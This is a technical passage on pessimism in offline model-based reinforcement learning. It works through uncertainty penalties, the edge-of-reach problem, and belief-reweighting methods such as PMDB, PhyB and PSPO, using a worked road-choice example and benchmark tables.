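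It can still limit how large $G$ could be. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, all values lie between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Moving a share of the probability to other next states can't change the average value by more than that share times this range. So if $u(s,a)$ is at least the total variation distance between $\hat T$ and $T$ at every state and action,

$$J(\pi,T)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\pi,\hat T}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],\qquad\lambda=\frac{\gamma\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

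An agent that plans with the penalised reward therefore maximises a lower bound on its true return. It also can't do much worse than any policy that stays where the model is accurate. Let $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ be the total discounted uncertainty that a policy $\pi$ encounters in the model. The model may undervalue $\pi$ by up to $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$, and the penalty subtracts another $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$, so the chosen policy's true return is at least $J(\pi,T)-2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$.

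At the fork, places are worth between 0 and 100 and there is no discounting, so $\lambda=100$. The learned model gives the new road a success probability of 0.67, which is 0.47 too high if $p=0.2$. To be safe under all three candidates, $u$ must therefore be at least 0.47. With $u=0.47$, the road's penalised value is 20, which is also its worst-case value. For the canal road, the model is wrong by 0.5 whichever candidate is true, so the penalised value is 5, a valid but unhelpful lower bound on 55. Under these penalties, the agent takes the known road.

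The first comparison used the standard deviation of 0.27 as $u$, which is too small for the bound to hold. The new road's value came out at about 40, but the road is worth only 20 if $p=0.2$.

MOPO's own $u$ has no guarantee either, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. They tune $\lambda$, using values from 0.5 to 5 on the standard benchmarks. Their $u$ also includes randomness in the environment. If an agent knew that $p$ was exactly 0.6, the outcome of a journey would still have a standard deviation of 0.49, so this kind of penalty would discourage the agent from taking a road it understood perfectly.

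Kidambi and colleagues prove a similar bound for MOReL. If the agent knows the distribution of starting states and rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, a policy's return in the pessimistic model exceeds its true return by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\eta$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $R_{\max}=1$ and a model that is 99% accurate on known pairs, this comes to 198. Returns range only from $-100$ to 100, so the bound is almost uninformative. Reducing the excess to 10 would require a model that is about 99.95% accurate.

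How much the pessimistic model can undervalue a policy depends partly on how soon the policy tries something unknown. At $\gamma=0.99$, the part of the bound due to HALT is about 95% smaller if the policy first does so after 300 steps rather than immediately.

### The penalty as a weak adversary

Ni and colleagues derive a penalty from worst-case planning instead. They replace the hard limit on the adversary with a price. The adversary may choose any distribution $q$ over next states, but pays $\alpha$ for each unit of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between $q$ and the reference dynamics $T$:

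$$\min_q\;\sum_{s'}q(s')V(s')+\alpha\sum_{s'}q(s')\ln\frac{q(s')}{T(s'\mid s,a)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence. It is zero if $q$ equals $T$, and it grows as they move apart. The Donsker–Varadhan formula gives the minimum as

$$-\alpha\ln\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{-V(s')/\alpha}$$

The adversary reaches it by multiplying each next state's probability by $e^{-V(s')/\alpha}$ and normalising, which makes bad next states more likely. If $\alpha$ is large, the adversary can afford only small changes, and expanding the logarithm gives

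$$\mathbb E_T[V(s')]-\frac{1}{2\alpha}\operatorname{Var}_T[V(s')]+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\right)$$

(Ni and colleagues print the remainder as $O(1/\alpha^3)$, but the next term of the expansion is of order $1/\alpha^2$.)

Suppose $p=0.6$ on the new road. The average is 60 and the variance is 2,400. At $\alpha=200$, the adversary lowers the success probability to about 0.48, and the exact minimum is 53.9. The approximation gives 54. At $\alpha=10$, the exact minimum is 9.2 but the approximation gives $-60$, even though no outcome on this road is worth less than 0. The variance penalty is therefore a good approximation only when the adversary is weak.

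The derivation doesn't quite justify what penalised methods do. In the formula, $T$ is the true dynamics, so the variance comes entirely from randomness in the environment. But an agent has only an ensemble, and Ni and colleagues note that an ensemble's variance mixes environmental randomness with epistemic uncertainty.

For the new road, the earlier calculation gave a variance of 1,490 from randomness and 721 from disagreement between the candidates. The derivation supports a penalty on the variance from randomness, but not on the variance from disagreement. Justifying a penalty on disagreement would require letting the adversary change the candidates' weights instead of the next-state probabilities, which leads to exponential tilting of the belief.

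The formula also contains the variance of the next state's *value*, whereas MOPO and MOReL measure uncertainty about the next state itself. This difference is crucial on the canal road.

### Disagreement that does no harm

Guo and colleagues object to both MOPO and MOReL on the grounds that disagreement about the next state can be harmless, which the canal road illustrates. They add that even quite different futures do no harm if their rewards are similar.

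If $u$ is the standard deviation of the next-state probability, the new road's penalised value is about $67-0.27\lambda$, the canal road's is $55-0.5\lambda$, and the known road's is 50. The canal road's value is 12 lower than the new road's at $\lambda=0$ and falls faster as $\lambda$ grows, so no positive penalty makes it the best choice. At $\lambda\approx63$, the preferred road changes from the new one to the known one.

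MOReL's threshold has the same problem. The candidates' probabilities differ by up to 0.7 on the new road and by 1 on the canal road, so any threshold that permits the canal road also permits the new road, and the agent prefers the new road.

The agent can avoid this by penalising roads whose value varies across the candidates. It calculates each road's value under every candidate and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of those values. The standard deviation is about 27 for the new road, whose values are 20, 60 and 90, and zero for the others.

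| Penalty | New road | Canal road | Known road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **67** | 55 | 50 |
| On next state, $\lambda=50$ | **53.6** | 30 | 50 |
| On next state, $\lambda=100$ | 40.1 | 5 | **50** |
| On value, weight 0.3 | **58.9** | 55 | 50 |
| On value, weight 1 | 40.1 | **55** | 50 |

The agent now takes the canal road at any weight above about 0.45. The two kinds of penalty affect the new road in the same way, because success or failure there determines the whole payoff.

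Next-state penalties are loose because the lower bound replaced $V_T^\pi$, which the agent doesn't know, with the full range of possible values. For the canal road, $G$ is exactly zero, but the bound allows for an error of 50. *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes next-state penalties as loose bounds on the error in the Bellman backup, which is the quantity that matters. Its method, MOBILE, computes a backup with each ensemble member, using the same value function for all of them, and penalises the standard deviation of the results. In the paper's tests, this measure was much closer to the true error, and MOBILE outperformed earlier methods on most tasks.

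Harmless disagreement also seems to occur in practice. With the camera-based ensemble described earlier, a next-state penalty would have made an agent avoid new lighting more than slippery floors.

But a penalty on value depends on the value function being roughly right. If the value function wrongly rates two places as equally good, the penalty won't account for the danger of confusing them. Yu and colleagues measured uncertainty in the model instead because the standard techniques for estimating uncertainty are well developed for prediction and had worked poorly for value functions.

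A penalty based on standard deviation also counts unexpectedly good outcomes against an action. Suppose another road is worth 100 if $p=0.2$ and 50 otherwise. Its average is 60 and its standard deviation is 20, so with a weight above 0.5 the agent ranks it below the known road, which is worth 50, even though it is never worse. Penalties also add up over a journey as if every stage would turn out worse than expected. If ten stages have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 10, the standard deviation of their total is about 32, but penalties with a weight of 1 subtract 100.

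MOBILE estimates each backup by sampling next states. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the resulting penalties are too noisy at practical sample sizes, and computes the spread without sampling. If every member had $p=0.6$ but estimated the new road's value from one sampled journey, each estimate would be 0 or 100. Their standard deviation would be about 49 even though the members agreed on $p$.

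Other successors keep the penalty but change the measure of uncertainty. Ni and colleagues list versions based on how often a state and action occur in the data, and on the distance to the nearest recorded examples. *VIPO* describes heuristic uncertainty estimates as unreliable and uses value earlier, training the model itself to agree with the data about the value of the recorded behaviour. This should focus the model on distinctions that affect reward, though only as far as the recorded behaviour reveals them.

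### What happens when the model is perfect

Penalties clearly help in some experiments. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated robot running and changed the rewards so that the robot had to learn to jump. MOPO's average return was 4,017 with its penalty and $-981$ without it, although the runs without it varied greatly. When the task was just to run, the average was 6,406 with the penalty and 6,409 without it.

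This fits the idea that a penalty protects against model errors, which should be worst when the agent has to leave the data. If that were the whole explanation, an agent with a perfect model would need no penalty. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator and changing nothing else. The penalties of MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE are then all zero, because no uncertainty is left.

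The table shows results for three simulated robots. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "mixed" data from its whole training history, and "medium-expert" data from both a partly trained and a fully trained policy. Sims and colleagues designed the RAVL method in response.

| | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
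| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

A perfect model made performance much worse on five of the nine datasets. The HalfCheetah results changed less, two of them hardly at all, so the phrase "completely fail" in the paper's abstract is too strong.

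Sims and colleagues attribute the failure to the short rollouts. To learn from the last step of a rollout, the agent needs an estimate of the final state's value. Usually other rollouts pass through that state and continue, so the agent can correct its estimate. But some states are so far from the data that a rollout can reach them only on its last step. The agent never simulates an action from these "edge-of-reach" states, so it never learns their value.

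Suppose every rollout that takes a certain road stops at the same junction. If the value function wrongly assigns the junction a value of 500, no rollout will correct the error. The agent will prefer that road, and repeated backups will spread the error to the states that lead to the junction. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a rollout of five steps, about 95% of the error reaches the state where the rollout began.

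In a simple test, an agent moved around a plane with known dynamics, using 10-step rollouts for a 30-step task. It ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Supplying the correct values at edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of the states encountered in training, fixed the problem completely.

The same thing seems to happen with learned models. Without a penalty, the estimated values on one Walker2d dataset grew beyond $10^{10}$, which would require rewards of about $10^8$ per step. The agent's imagined rewards were about 4 per step, the same as in the real simulator, whereas one would expect model exploitation to inflate them.

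Sims and colleagues argue that penalties work mostly by accidentally keeping the agent away from edge-of-reach states, since both model uncertainty and edge-of-reach states tend to be found far from the data. RAVL keeps the agent away from these states deliberately. It trains at least ten value functions and uses the lowest estimate, because the functions disagree most where none of them has been trained. RAVL roughly matched MOBILE with learned models and kept working with the true dynamics.

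I find the argument convincing for these benchmarks, where models are accurate over a few steps. I am a bit less sure that existing penalties work by accident. Across three datasets, the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value functions was only 0.27 to 0.49. In tasks where the agent sees only camera images, RAVL also did better when Sims and colleagues kept a penalty for model uncertainty, so model errors probably matter there.

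The result also shows a gap between the lower bound and the algorithms it inspired. The bound applies to the return of complete rollouts in the penalised model. An agent that stops each rollout after five steps and uses an untrained value estimate for the remaining return isn't computing that quantity, even if its $u$ is large enough everywhere.

The original form of MOReL may avoid much of this problem because, with $\gamma=0.99$, an error at the end of a 500-step rollout contributes less than 1% of its size to the value at the start. NEUBAY, by Ni and colleagues, relies on the same effect, using long rollouts to control overestimated values without a penalty.

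## How reweighting the belief changes policy evaluation

On the new road, averaging over the belief gives a value of 67 and worst-case planning gives 20. Averaging uses the agent's weights unchanged, while worst-case planning ignores them. Guo and colleagues designed Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief (PMDB) to fall between the two. It keeps every candidate in the belief but, when sampling, favours those under which the current policy does badly.

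Each time the agent takes an imagined action, PMDB draws $N$ candidates from the belief and calculates the expected value of the next state under each. It then sorts the candidates from worst to best and uses the $k$-th to generate the next state. With $N=2$ and $k=1$, PMDB uses the worse of two random candidates.

On the new road, the worse of two draws is $p=0.2$ unless both draws miss it. Each draw misses it with probability 0.8, so its weight rises from 0.2 to $1-0.8^2=0.36$. Both draws are $p=0.9$ with probability 0.25, which leaves 0.39 for $p=0.6$. The road's value is now

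$$0.36\times20+0.39\times60+0.25\times90=53.1$$

The canal road has a value of 55 under every candidate, so sorting the candidates doesn't change its value. The agent takes the canal road, whose value the penalty on next states had cut to 5.

A PMDB agent also considers how probable the bad candidate is. If $p=0.2$ had a weight of only 0.001, as in an earlier example, the worse of two draws would give the new road a value of 71.6. The agent would then take the new road, whereas a worst-case planner would not.

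Guo and colleagues describe the procedure as a game in which the agent chooses an action, $N$ candidates are drawn at random, and a second player picks one of them. The value of $k$ fixes which one it picks. At $k=1$ the second player works against the agent but can only choose from the candidates drawn, and at $k=N$ it helps the agent.

### The backup and why it converges

Write $g_Q(T)$ for the average value of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$ if the dynamics are $T$:

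$$g_Q(T)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')$$

The PMDB backup is then

$$(\mathcal B_{N,k}Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\;\mathbb E_{T_1,\dots,T_N\sim b}\Big[k\text{-th lowest of }g_Q(T_1),\dots,g_Q(T_N)\Big]$$

The convergence argument for an ordinary backup relied on weights that stay fixed across backups. Here the selected candidate depends on $Q$, so the argument needs an extra step.

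Suppose two guesses $Q$ and $U$ differ by at most $d$ everywhere. Each candidate's next value under $Q$ is then within $d$ of its next value under $U$. Let $m$ be the $k$-th lowest next value under $U$. At least $k$ candidates have values of at most $m$ under $U$, and those same candidates have values of at most $m+d$ under $Q$, so the $k$-th lowest value under $Q$ can't exceed $m+d$. The same argument works with $Q$ and $U$ swapped, so the two $k$-th lowest values differ by at most $d$ for any set of draws, and so do their averages over draws. Multiplying by $\gamma$ shrinks the gap to at most $\gamma d$, so repeated backups converge from any starting guess.

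Similar counting shows that raising a candidate's next value can never lower the result. The standard-deviation penalty does not guarantee this, and it can rank a road worth 100 if $p=0.2$ and 50 otherwise below the known road, which is worth 50. Taking the lower of two draws values the first road at $0.04\times100+0.96\times50=52$, so it ranks above the known road.

### The equivalent reweighted belief

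Biased sampling from one belief gives the same result as unbiased sampling from another. To find the second belief, suppose first that the original belief covers so many candidates that ties have probability zero. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a random candidate's next value is at most $x$, and $f(x)$ the corresponding density.

For the $k$-th lowest of $N$ draws to land at $x$, one draw must land there, $k-1$ must land below it and $N-k$ above it. Counting the ways to assign the draws to these roles gives the density

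$$\frac{N!}{(k-1)!\,(N-k)!}\;F(x)^{k-1}\,[1-F(x)]^{N-k}\;f(x)$$

A single unbiased draw would have density $f(x)$. The rest of the expression is therefore the factor by which PMDB changes the weight of a candidate whose next value is $x$:

$$\tilde b(T\mid s,a)\;\propto\;F\big(g_Q(T)\big)^{k-1}\,\big[1-F\big(g_Q(T)\big)\big]^{N-k}\;b(T)$$

Guo and colleagues prove that a policy has the same value in the game as in an ordinary MDP whose dynamics are the average of the candidates under $\tilde b$. The $Q$ in the formula is that policy's converged value function, so $\tilde b$ generally differs between policies.

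The factor peaks at $F=(k-1)/(N-1)$. Guo and colleagues use $N=10$ and $k=2$ in their main experiments, so the peak is at the 11% quantile. A candidate at that quantile has 3.9 times its weight in the original belief, and one at the median has 0.18 times its original weight.

For $k=2$, the factor falls to zero as $F$ approaches zero, because a candidate can only be second worst if an even worse one is drawn. Suppose the agent gives a disaster a probability of 0.1%. The second worst of ten draws is the disaster only if at least two draws are, which has a probability of about 0.0045%. The disaster therefore gets about 1/22 of the weight it has in a plain average. Any disaster with a probability below about 2.5% also gets less weight than in a plain average. This may be useful if the worst network in an ensemble is usually just badly trained, but not if that network is the only one that predicted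 a real danger. With $k=1$, rare disasters do not lose weight in this way.

The density formula fails when the belief has only a few candidates. On the new road, $F$ is 0.2, 0.5 and 1 at the three values. For the lower of two draws, the formula gives factors proportional to 0.8, 0.5 and 0, and a value of about 39 instead of 53.1. It drops $p=0.9$ completely, although both draws pick that candidate a quarter of the time. A discrete belief requires the exact probability

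$$\Pr(k\text{-th lowest}\le x)=\sum_{j=k}^{N}\binom{N}{j}F(x)^j\,[1-F(x)]^{N-j}$$

and the differences between successive values of $x$ give the weights. For the middle of three draws, the probability of getting $p=0.2$ is $3\times0.2^2\times0.8+0.2^3=0.104$. The probability of getting at most $p=0.6$ is 0.5, so the other weights are 0.396 and 0.5. (The algorithm itself needs neither formula, since it sorts actual draws.)

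The table shows the exact weights and the resulting choice between the new road and the canal road.

| $N$ | $k$ | $p=0.2$ | $p=0.6$ | $p=0.9$ | New road | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 67.0 | new road |
| 2 | 1 | 0.360 | 0.390 | 0.250 | 53.1 | canal road |
| 3 | 2 | 0.104 | 0.396 | 0.500 | 70.8 | new road |
| 10 | 1 | 0.893 | 0.106 | 0.001 | 24.3 | canal road |
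| 10 | 2 | 0.624 | 0.365 | 0.011 | 35.4 | canal road |
| 10 | 3 | 0.322 | 0.623 | 0.055 | 48.8 | canal road |
| 10 | 4 | 0.121 | 0.707 | 0.172 | 60.3 | new road |

PMDB isn't pessimistic at every setting. For example, using the middle of three draws gives the new road a value above its average, because it puts less weight on both ends of the belief, and on this road the bad end is farther from the middle.

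Guo and colleagues prove that a policy's value never rises as $N$ grows with $k$ fixed, and never falls as $k$ grows with $N$ fixed. An extra draw either lowers the $k$-th lowest value or leaves it unchanged, and the $(k+1)$-th lowest is never below the $k$-th. The backup preserves the ordering of values, so the same inequalities hold at its fixed point.

Several familiar methods are special cases. With $N=k=1$, the agent samples one candidate per step from the original belief. With $k=1$ and growing $N$, the value approaches the worst case over all candidates allowed by the belief. If $k$ grows with $N$ so that $(k-1)/(N-1)$ stays at $\delta$, the weights concentrate on the candidate at the $\delta$-quantile. Guo and colleagues show that this is equivalent to worst-case planning over a set that excludes the worst fraction $\delta$ of candidates for the current policy. Because this set changes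 with the policy, it avoids their objection to fixed uncertainty sets. But PMDB takes a new quantile at every step, so the result isn't the $\delta$-quantile of the whole return, and caution accumulates over a trajectory.

Reweighting multiplies the belief by a factor, so a candidate with zero weight stays at zero. For example, if no candidate includes a wrecked vehicle, no choice of $N$ and $k$ will make the agent avoid one.

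### Improving the policy

Evaluating one policy takes many rounds of backups and would give only one gradient for improving it. Guo and colleagues therefore make larger policy updates. They choose a reference policy $\mu$ and, at each time step, reduce the reward by $\alpha$ times the KL divergence between the new policy and $\mu$. This keeps the new policy close to $\mu$, which the agent has already evaluated.

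The penalised problem has its own backup, in which the value of a next state is

$$\alpha\ln\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s')\,e^{Q(s',a')/\alpha}$$

Otherwise the backup is the same as before, including the $k$-th lowest of $N$ draws, and it also converges. The best policy for the penalised problem is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\mu(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

The agent then makes this policy the new reference and repeats the procedure.

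At the fork, the lower of two draws gives a value of 53.1 for the new road, 55 for the canal road and 50 for the known road. An agent that starts with equal probabilities for the three roads and uses $\alpha=10$ takes the canal road with probability 0.41 after one round and 0.86 after ten. Its average value rises from 52.7 to 53.1 after one round and 54.7 after ten.

Guo and colleagues prove that a policy's value in the game, $J_{N,k}(\pi)$, never falls from one policy to the next. In the penalised problem with $\pi_i$ as the reference, the penalty for $\pi_i$ is zero, so its penalised value is $J_{N,k}(\pi_i)$. The next policy, $\pi_{i+1}$, has a penalised value at least as high, and removing the penalty can't lower it. The proof only requires $\pi_{i+1}$ to be a better solution to the penalised problem than $\pi_i$, not the best one.

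The guarantee covers $J_{N,k}$, the agent's own pessimistic estimate. The return in the true environment can still fall, because a policy that looks better under the reweighted belief may be worse under the true dynamics. The proof also assumes exact values, which the practical algorithm replaces with neural networks. The algorithm uses a slowly moving average of the policy as the reference and trains the value function on both imagined and recorded transitions. During training on one HalfCheetah dataset, the estimated return dropped sharply and then recovered, while the real return stayed stable. Exact updates would have prevented the drop. Guo and colleagues suspect that the policy had moved away from the data, into regions where the candidates differ more and the second player can find worse ones.

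### Varying $k$ and $N$

Guo and colleagues varied $k$ with $N=10$, and then $N$ with $k=2$, to see how the degree of pessimism affects real performance. Their belief was an equally weighted ensemble of 100 networks, and their data came from a partly trained policy. The table orders the settings from most to least pessimistic by the average position of the selected candidate in the belief, $k/(N+1)$. Each pair of columns gives the estimated score in the game and the real score in the simulator.

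| $N$ | $k$ | Hopper est. | Hopper real | Walker2d est. | Walker2d real | HalfCheetah est. | HalfCheetah real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 91.6 | 106.2 | 33.3 | 82.6 | 63.1 | 70.7 |
| 15 | 2 | 103.1 | **107.3** | 68.3 | 92.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 105.2 | 106.8 | 77.2 | 94.2 | 67.3 | 75.6 |
| 10 | 3 | 106.6 | 90.8 | 82.5 | 105.1 | 70.1 | 77.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 108.6 | 90.2 | 101.7 | **112.7** | 69.5 | **79.8** |

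The estimates rise as pessimism falls, as the theorem predicts, apart from a small reversal at the end for HalfCheetah. The real scores don't consistently rise. The least pessimistic setting did best on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, but on Hopper the real score fell by about 16 points when $k$ went from 2 to 3. Its standard deviation over four runs also jumped from 0.2 to 17.5, so probably only some runs failed.

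In the last two Hopper rows the agent's estimate is also higher than the real score, so it doesn't guarantee real performance. Nor could it have been used to detect the failures, because it rose as real performance fell. An offline agent can't find the right $k$ by testing its policies in the environment, so Guo and colleagues used $N=10$ and $k=2$ for every task in their main comparison.

They also tried drawing the ten candidates once and keeping them throughout training, which lowered the real scores by between 0.6 and about 4 points. They suggest that redrawing matters little when the belief is a uniform ensemble, but would matter more with an informative belief, because ten fixed draws would lose much of its information.

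### PhyB: mixing the lowest candidates

PMDB's degree of pessimism moves in jumps, since $N$ and $k$ are whole numbers. Lin and colleagues wanted a continuous setting. Their method, Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief (PhyB), also draws $N$ candidates at each step, but it mixes the lowest $k$ instead of using only the $k$-th. Writing $q_i$ for the next value under candidate $i$, it chooses weights that solve

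$$\min_{\alpha}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i q_i+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\ln\alpha_i\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad\alpha_i\propto e^{-q_i/\lambda}$$

The first term favours low values, and the second discourages putting all the weight on one candidate. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, PhyB uses only the lowest draw. As $\lambda$ grows, it approaches an equal mix of the lowest $k$ draws. With $k=N$ and very many draws, it multiplies the belief by $e^{-q/\lambda}$, the exponential tilting an adversary would choose if it were penalised for changing the candidates' weights.

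With PhyB's standard $N=10$ and $k=5$, the new road's value is between 24.3 and 47.8, depending on $\lambda$, so the agent takes the canal road at any $\lambda$. The published $\lambda$ of 0.33 would give 24.3, because when values differ by 30 or 40, the lowest draw gets practically all the weight. Multiplying every reward by a constant would change PhyB's weights but not PMDB's, which depend only on the order of the candidates.

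PhyB's weights depend on the values, so raising the value under one draw can lower the value of the mix. Suppose the new road is worth 20 under the lowest draw and 60 under the second lowest, and $\lambda=20$. The weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the mix is worth 24.8. If the second value rises from 60 to 90, its weight drops to 0.03 and the mix falls to 22.1. This effect, which sorting can't produce, breaks the simple convergence argument.

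Lin and colleagues state in their main text that the backup is a contraction with factor $\gamma$. The proof in their appendix gives a larger factor and needs the condition

$$\lambda>\frac{\gamma\,\Delta_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest difference between the candidates' next values at any state and action. With their settings of $\lambda=0.33$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the candidates' next values could differ by at most about 0.007. The proof that pessimism changes steadily with $N$ and $k$ needs a weaker condition, $\lambda\ge\Delta_{\max}$, as does the proof that policy updates never lower the estimated value. They call the condition reasonable because the lowest $k$ values should be close together. But rewards of about 4 per step, as on Walker2d, add up to values of several hundred, and differences below 0.33 on that scale seem unlikely far from the data. Failing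 the condition doesn't mean that training will diverge, and their training curves look stable.

#### Is PhyB's estimate a lower bound?

Lin and colleagues describe PhyB's value as a "strict lower bound" on the true return if the $N$ draws always include the true dynamics. Their theorem gives something weaker. Let $\delta$ be the probability that the draws miss the true dynamics, and let $d_{\max}$ be the largest distance, in that case, between the true dynamics and the nearest mix of the selected candidates. On average over draws, the estimate can exceed the true return by at most

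$$\frac{2\delta\gamma^2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3}\,d_{\max}+\frac{\lambda\gamma\ln k}{1-\gamma}$$

If the draws always include the true dynamics, $\delta=0$ and the first term is zero, but the second term is zero only when $k=1$. With $\lambda=0.33$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $k=5$, the second term is 52.6, more than half the highest possible return of 100 when rewards are at most 1. The theorem's heading in the appendix more accurately describes the result as an *approximate* lower bound.

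The bound itself can fail, not just its proof. If the true $p$ is 0.2 and the draws are worth 20 and 60, the road is worth 20, but the mix at $\lambda=20$ overestimates it at 24.8. When the true dynamics are not among the lowest $k$, every selected candidate gives a lower next value than the true dynamics do, so the mix is a safe underestimate. The bound can fail only when the true dynamics are among the lowest $k$, which is when the agent most needs it to hold.

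The extra term arises because PhyB keeps the weights that solve its minimisation problem but not the minimum itself. The full minimum is

$$-\lambda\ln\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{-q_i/\lambda}$$

which is never above the lowest $q_i$. In the example, it is 17.5. PhyB's weighted average leaves out the second term of the problem, and so exceeds the minimum by up to $\lambda\ln k$. A backup that used the full minimum would be a lower bound whenever the draws include the truth, and it would contract for every $\lambda$, but it would be more pessimistic.

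The condition $\delta=0$ is also very hard to meet, since none of ten trained networks will match the real environment exactly. In the paper's training curves for HalfCheetah and Hopper, the estimate still stayed at or below the real return. This supports PhyB as a cautious estimate on those tasks, but the theorem doesn't explain this result.

Less pessimism often improved PhyB's scores, as it did PMDB's. On data that include expert behaviour, the best reported setting for all three robots was $N=k=5$, where PhyB discards none of its draws and only the exponential weights favour bad candidates. Lin and colleagues take the higher scores with larger $k$ as support for their theorem, but the theorem concerns estimated values, and PMDB's Hopper results show that real scores can move in the opposite direction from those estimates.

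### PSPO: weighting candidates by agreement with the critic

Lin is also first author of the paper on a second method, Posterior Sampling-based Policy Optimization (PSPO), which abandons pessimism altogether. Lin and colleagues define PSPO largely through the critic, the network that estimates Q-values. In the October 2026 version of their paper, PSPO favours candidates that agree with the current critic, whether those candidates predict good or bad outcomes for the policy.

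For $m$ pairs of state and action, taken from the data or from rollouts, PSPO compares the critic's value with the value that a backup under candidate $T$ alone would give:

$$\mathcal F(T)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big[Q(s_j,a_j)-(\mathcal B_TQ)(s_j,a_j)\Big]^2,\qquad P(T)\propto P_0(T)\,e^{-\beta\mathcal F(T)}$$

Here $P_0$ is a fixed prior, and $\beta$ sets how strongly disagreement counts. In the experiments, $P_0$ gives ten networks equal weight. PSPO recomputes the weights from $P_0$ as the critic changes and trains the critic and the policy on transitions from candidates drawn with these weights. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the one that collected the data.

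This reweighting risks confirming the critic's initial estimate. Take the agent's belief as the prior, with $\beta=1$, and suppose the critic initially values the new road at 67. The candidates would give 20, 60 and 90, so the squared gaps are 2,209, 49 and 529. Almost all the weight goes to $p=0.6$, and the critic moves to 60 and stays there. A critic that starts at 85 ends at 90, and one that starts at 30 ends at 20. The agent would take the new road in the first two cases and the canal road in the third, even though the data are the same in all three.

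If $\beta$ stays the same but the values are expressed in units of 100, the squared gaps are all below 1 and the weights hardly change. The critic then settles at the equivalent of about 68.6 from any starting point. So the method needs $\beta$ to be small relative to the scale of the values.

Lin and colleagues prove a convergence theorem with a condition of this kind. Their procedure alternates between two stages. The first holds the policy fixed and updates the critic and the weights until they agree, and the second holds the weights fixed and finds the best regularised policy. The whole procedure converges to a single critic, policy and set of weights if

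$$\beta D\Delta\;<\;\frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma+\gamma Q_{\max}/\alpha}$$

$D$ is the largest possible gap between a critic's value and a candidate's backup, $\Delta$ is the largest possible disagreement between two candidates' backups, $Q_{\max}$ limits the size of the Q-values, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the policy penalty.

At $\gamma=0.99$, this condition requires $\beta D\Delta$ to be below about 0.005. Two candidates' scores can differ by at most $2D\Delta$, so the theorem covers only cases in which PSPO changes the ratio of their weights by no more than about 1%.

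Reweighting had a large effect in the experiments. Lin and colleagues measured how evenly PSPO spreads its weight over ten models by calculating how many equally weighted models would give the same spread. At $\beta=1$, this number was between 1.3 and 2.0 for HalfCheetah and between 3.3 and 7.5 for Hopper, averaged over phases of training. Replacing the weights with equal ones lowered the score on all 18 datasets, by between 1.7% and 68.1%. However, the convergence theorem doesn't apply to weights this uneven.

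Nor does the estimated return have to improve from one cycle to the next. Lin and colleagues split the change into two parts:

$$\underbrace{J_{P_k}(\pi_{k+1})-J_{P_k}(\pi_k)}_{\text{new policy, old weights}}\;+\;\underbrace{J_{P_{k+1}}(\pi_{k+1})-J_{P_k}(\pi_{k+1})}_{\text{same policy, new weights}}$$

A small enough policy update makes the first part positive under their conditions. The second part can be positive or negative, so it may cancel the gain. PMDB avoids this problem because its weights come from the same sorted backup that defines a policy's value, so evaluating the new policy already includes recomputing them.

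PSPO's estimated returns were consistently higher than its real returns during training. Lin and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that the method is free of pessimism, but it also means that an agent can't use the estimate as a lower bound on its real return.

### Are value-dependent weights still a belief?

A belief about the dynamics should depend on what the agent has observed, not on the rewards. None of these weights meets this condition. Suppose someone swaps the rewards on the new road, so that success yields 0 and failure yields 100. No new journeys have taken place, but the lower of two draws now gives $p=0.9$ a weight of 0.75, up from 0.25, because it has become the worst candidate.

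The weights also differ between actions. On the new road, $p=0.2$ has a weight of 0.36. On the road that is worth 100 if $p=0.2$ and 50 otherwise, its weight is 0.04. The agent uses both weights at the same fork, although $p$ has the same value whichever road the agent takes.

Guo and colleagues suggest that PMDB performs a kind of posterior inference in which the evidence comes from the reward function. They build on a method that treats control as inference. It adds an imaginary observation that every action was optimal, which is more probable when rewards are high, and infers which actions would explain it. If the dynamics are unknown too, the same inference makes favourable dynamics more probable, as though the agent could choose how the world works. Guo and colleagues note that this leads to over-optimism, which they prevent by fixing the inferred distribution over dynamics to the reweighted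 belief and optimising only the policy.

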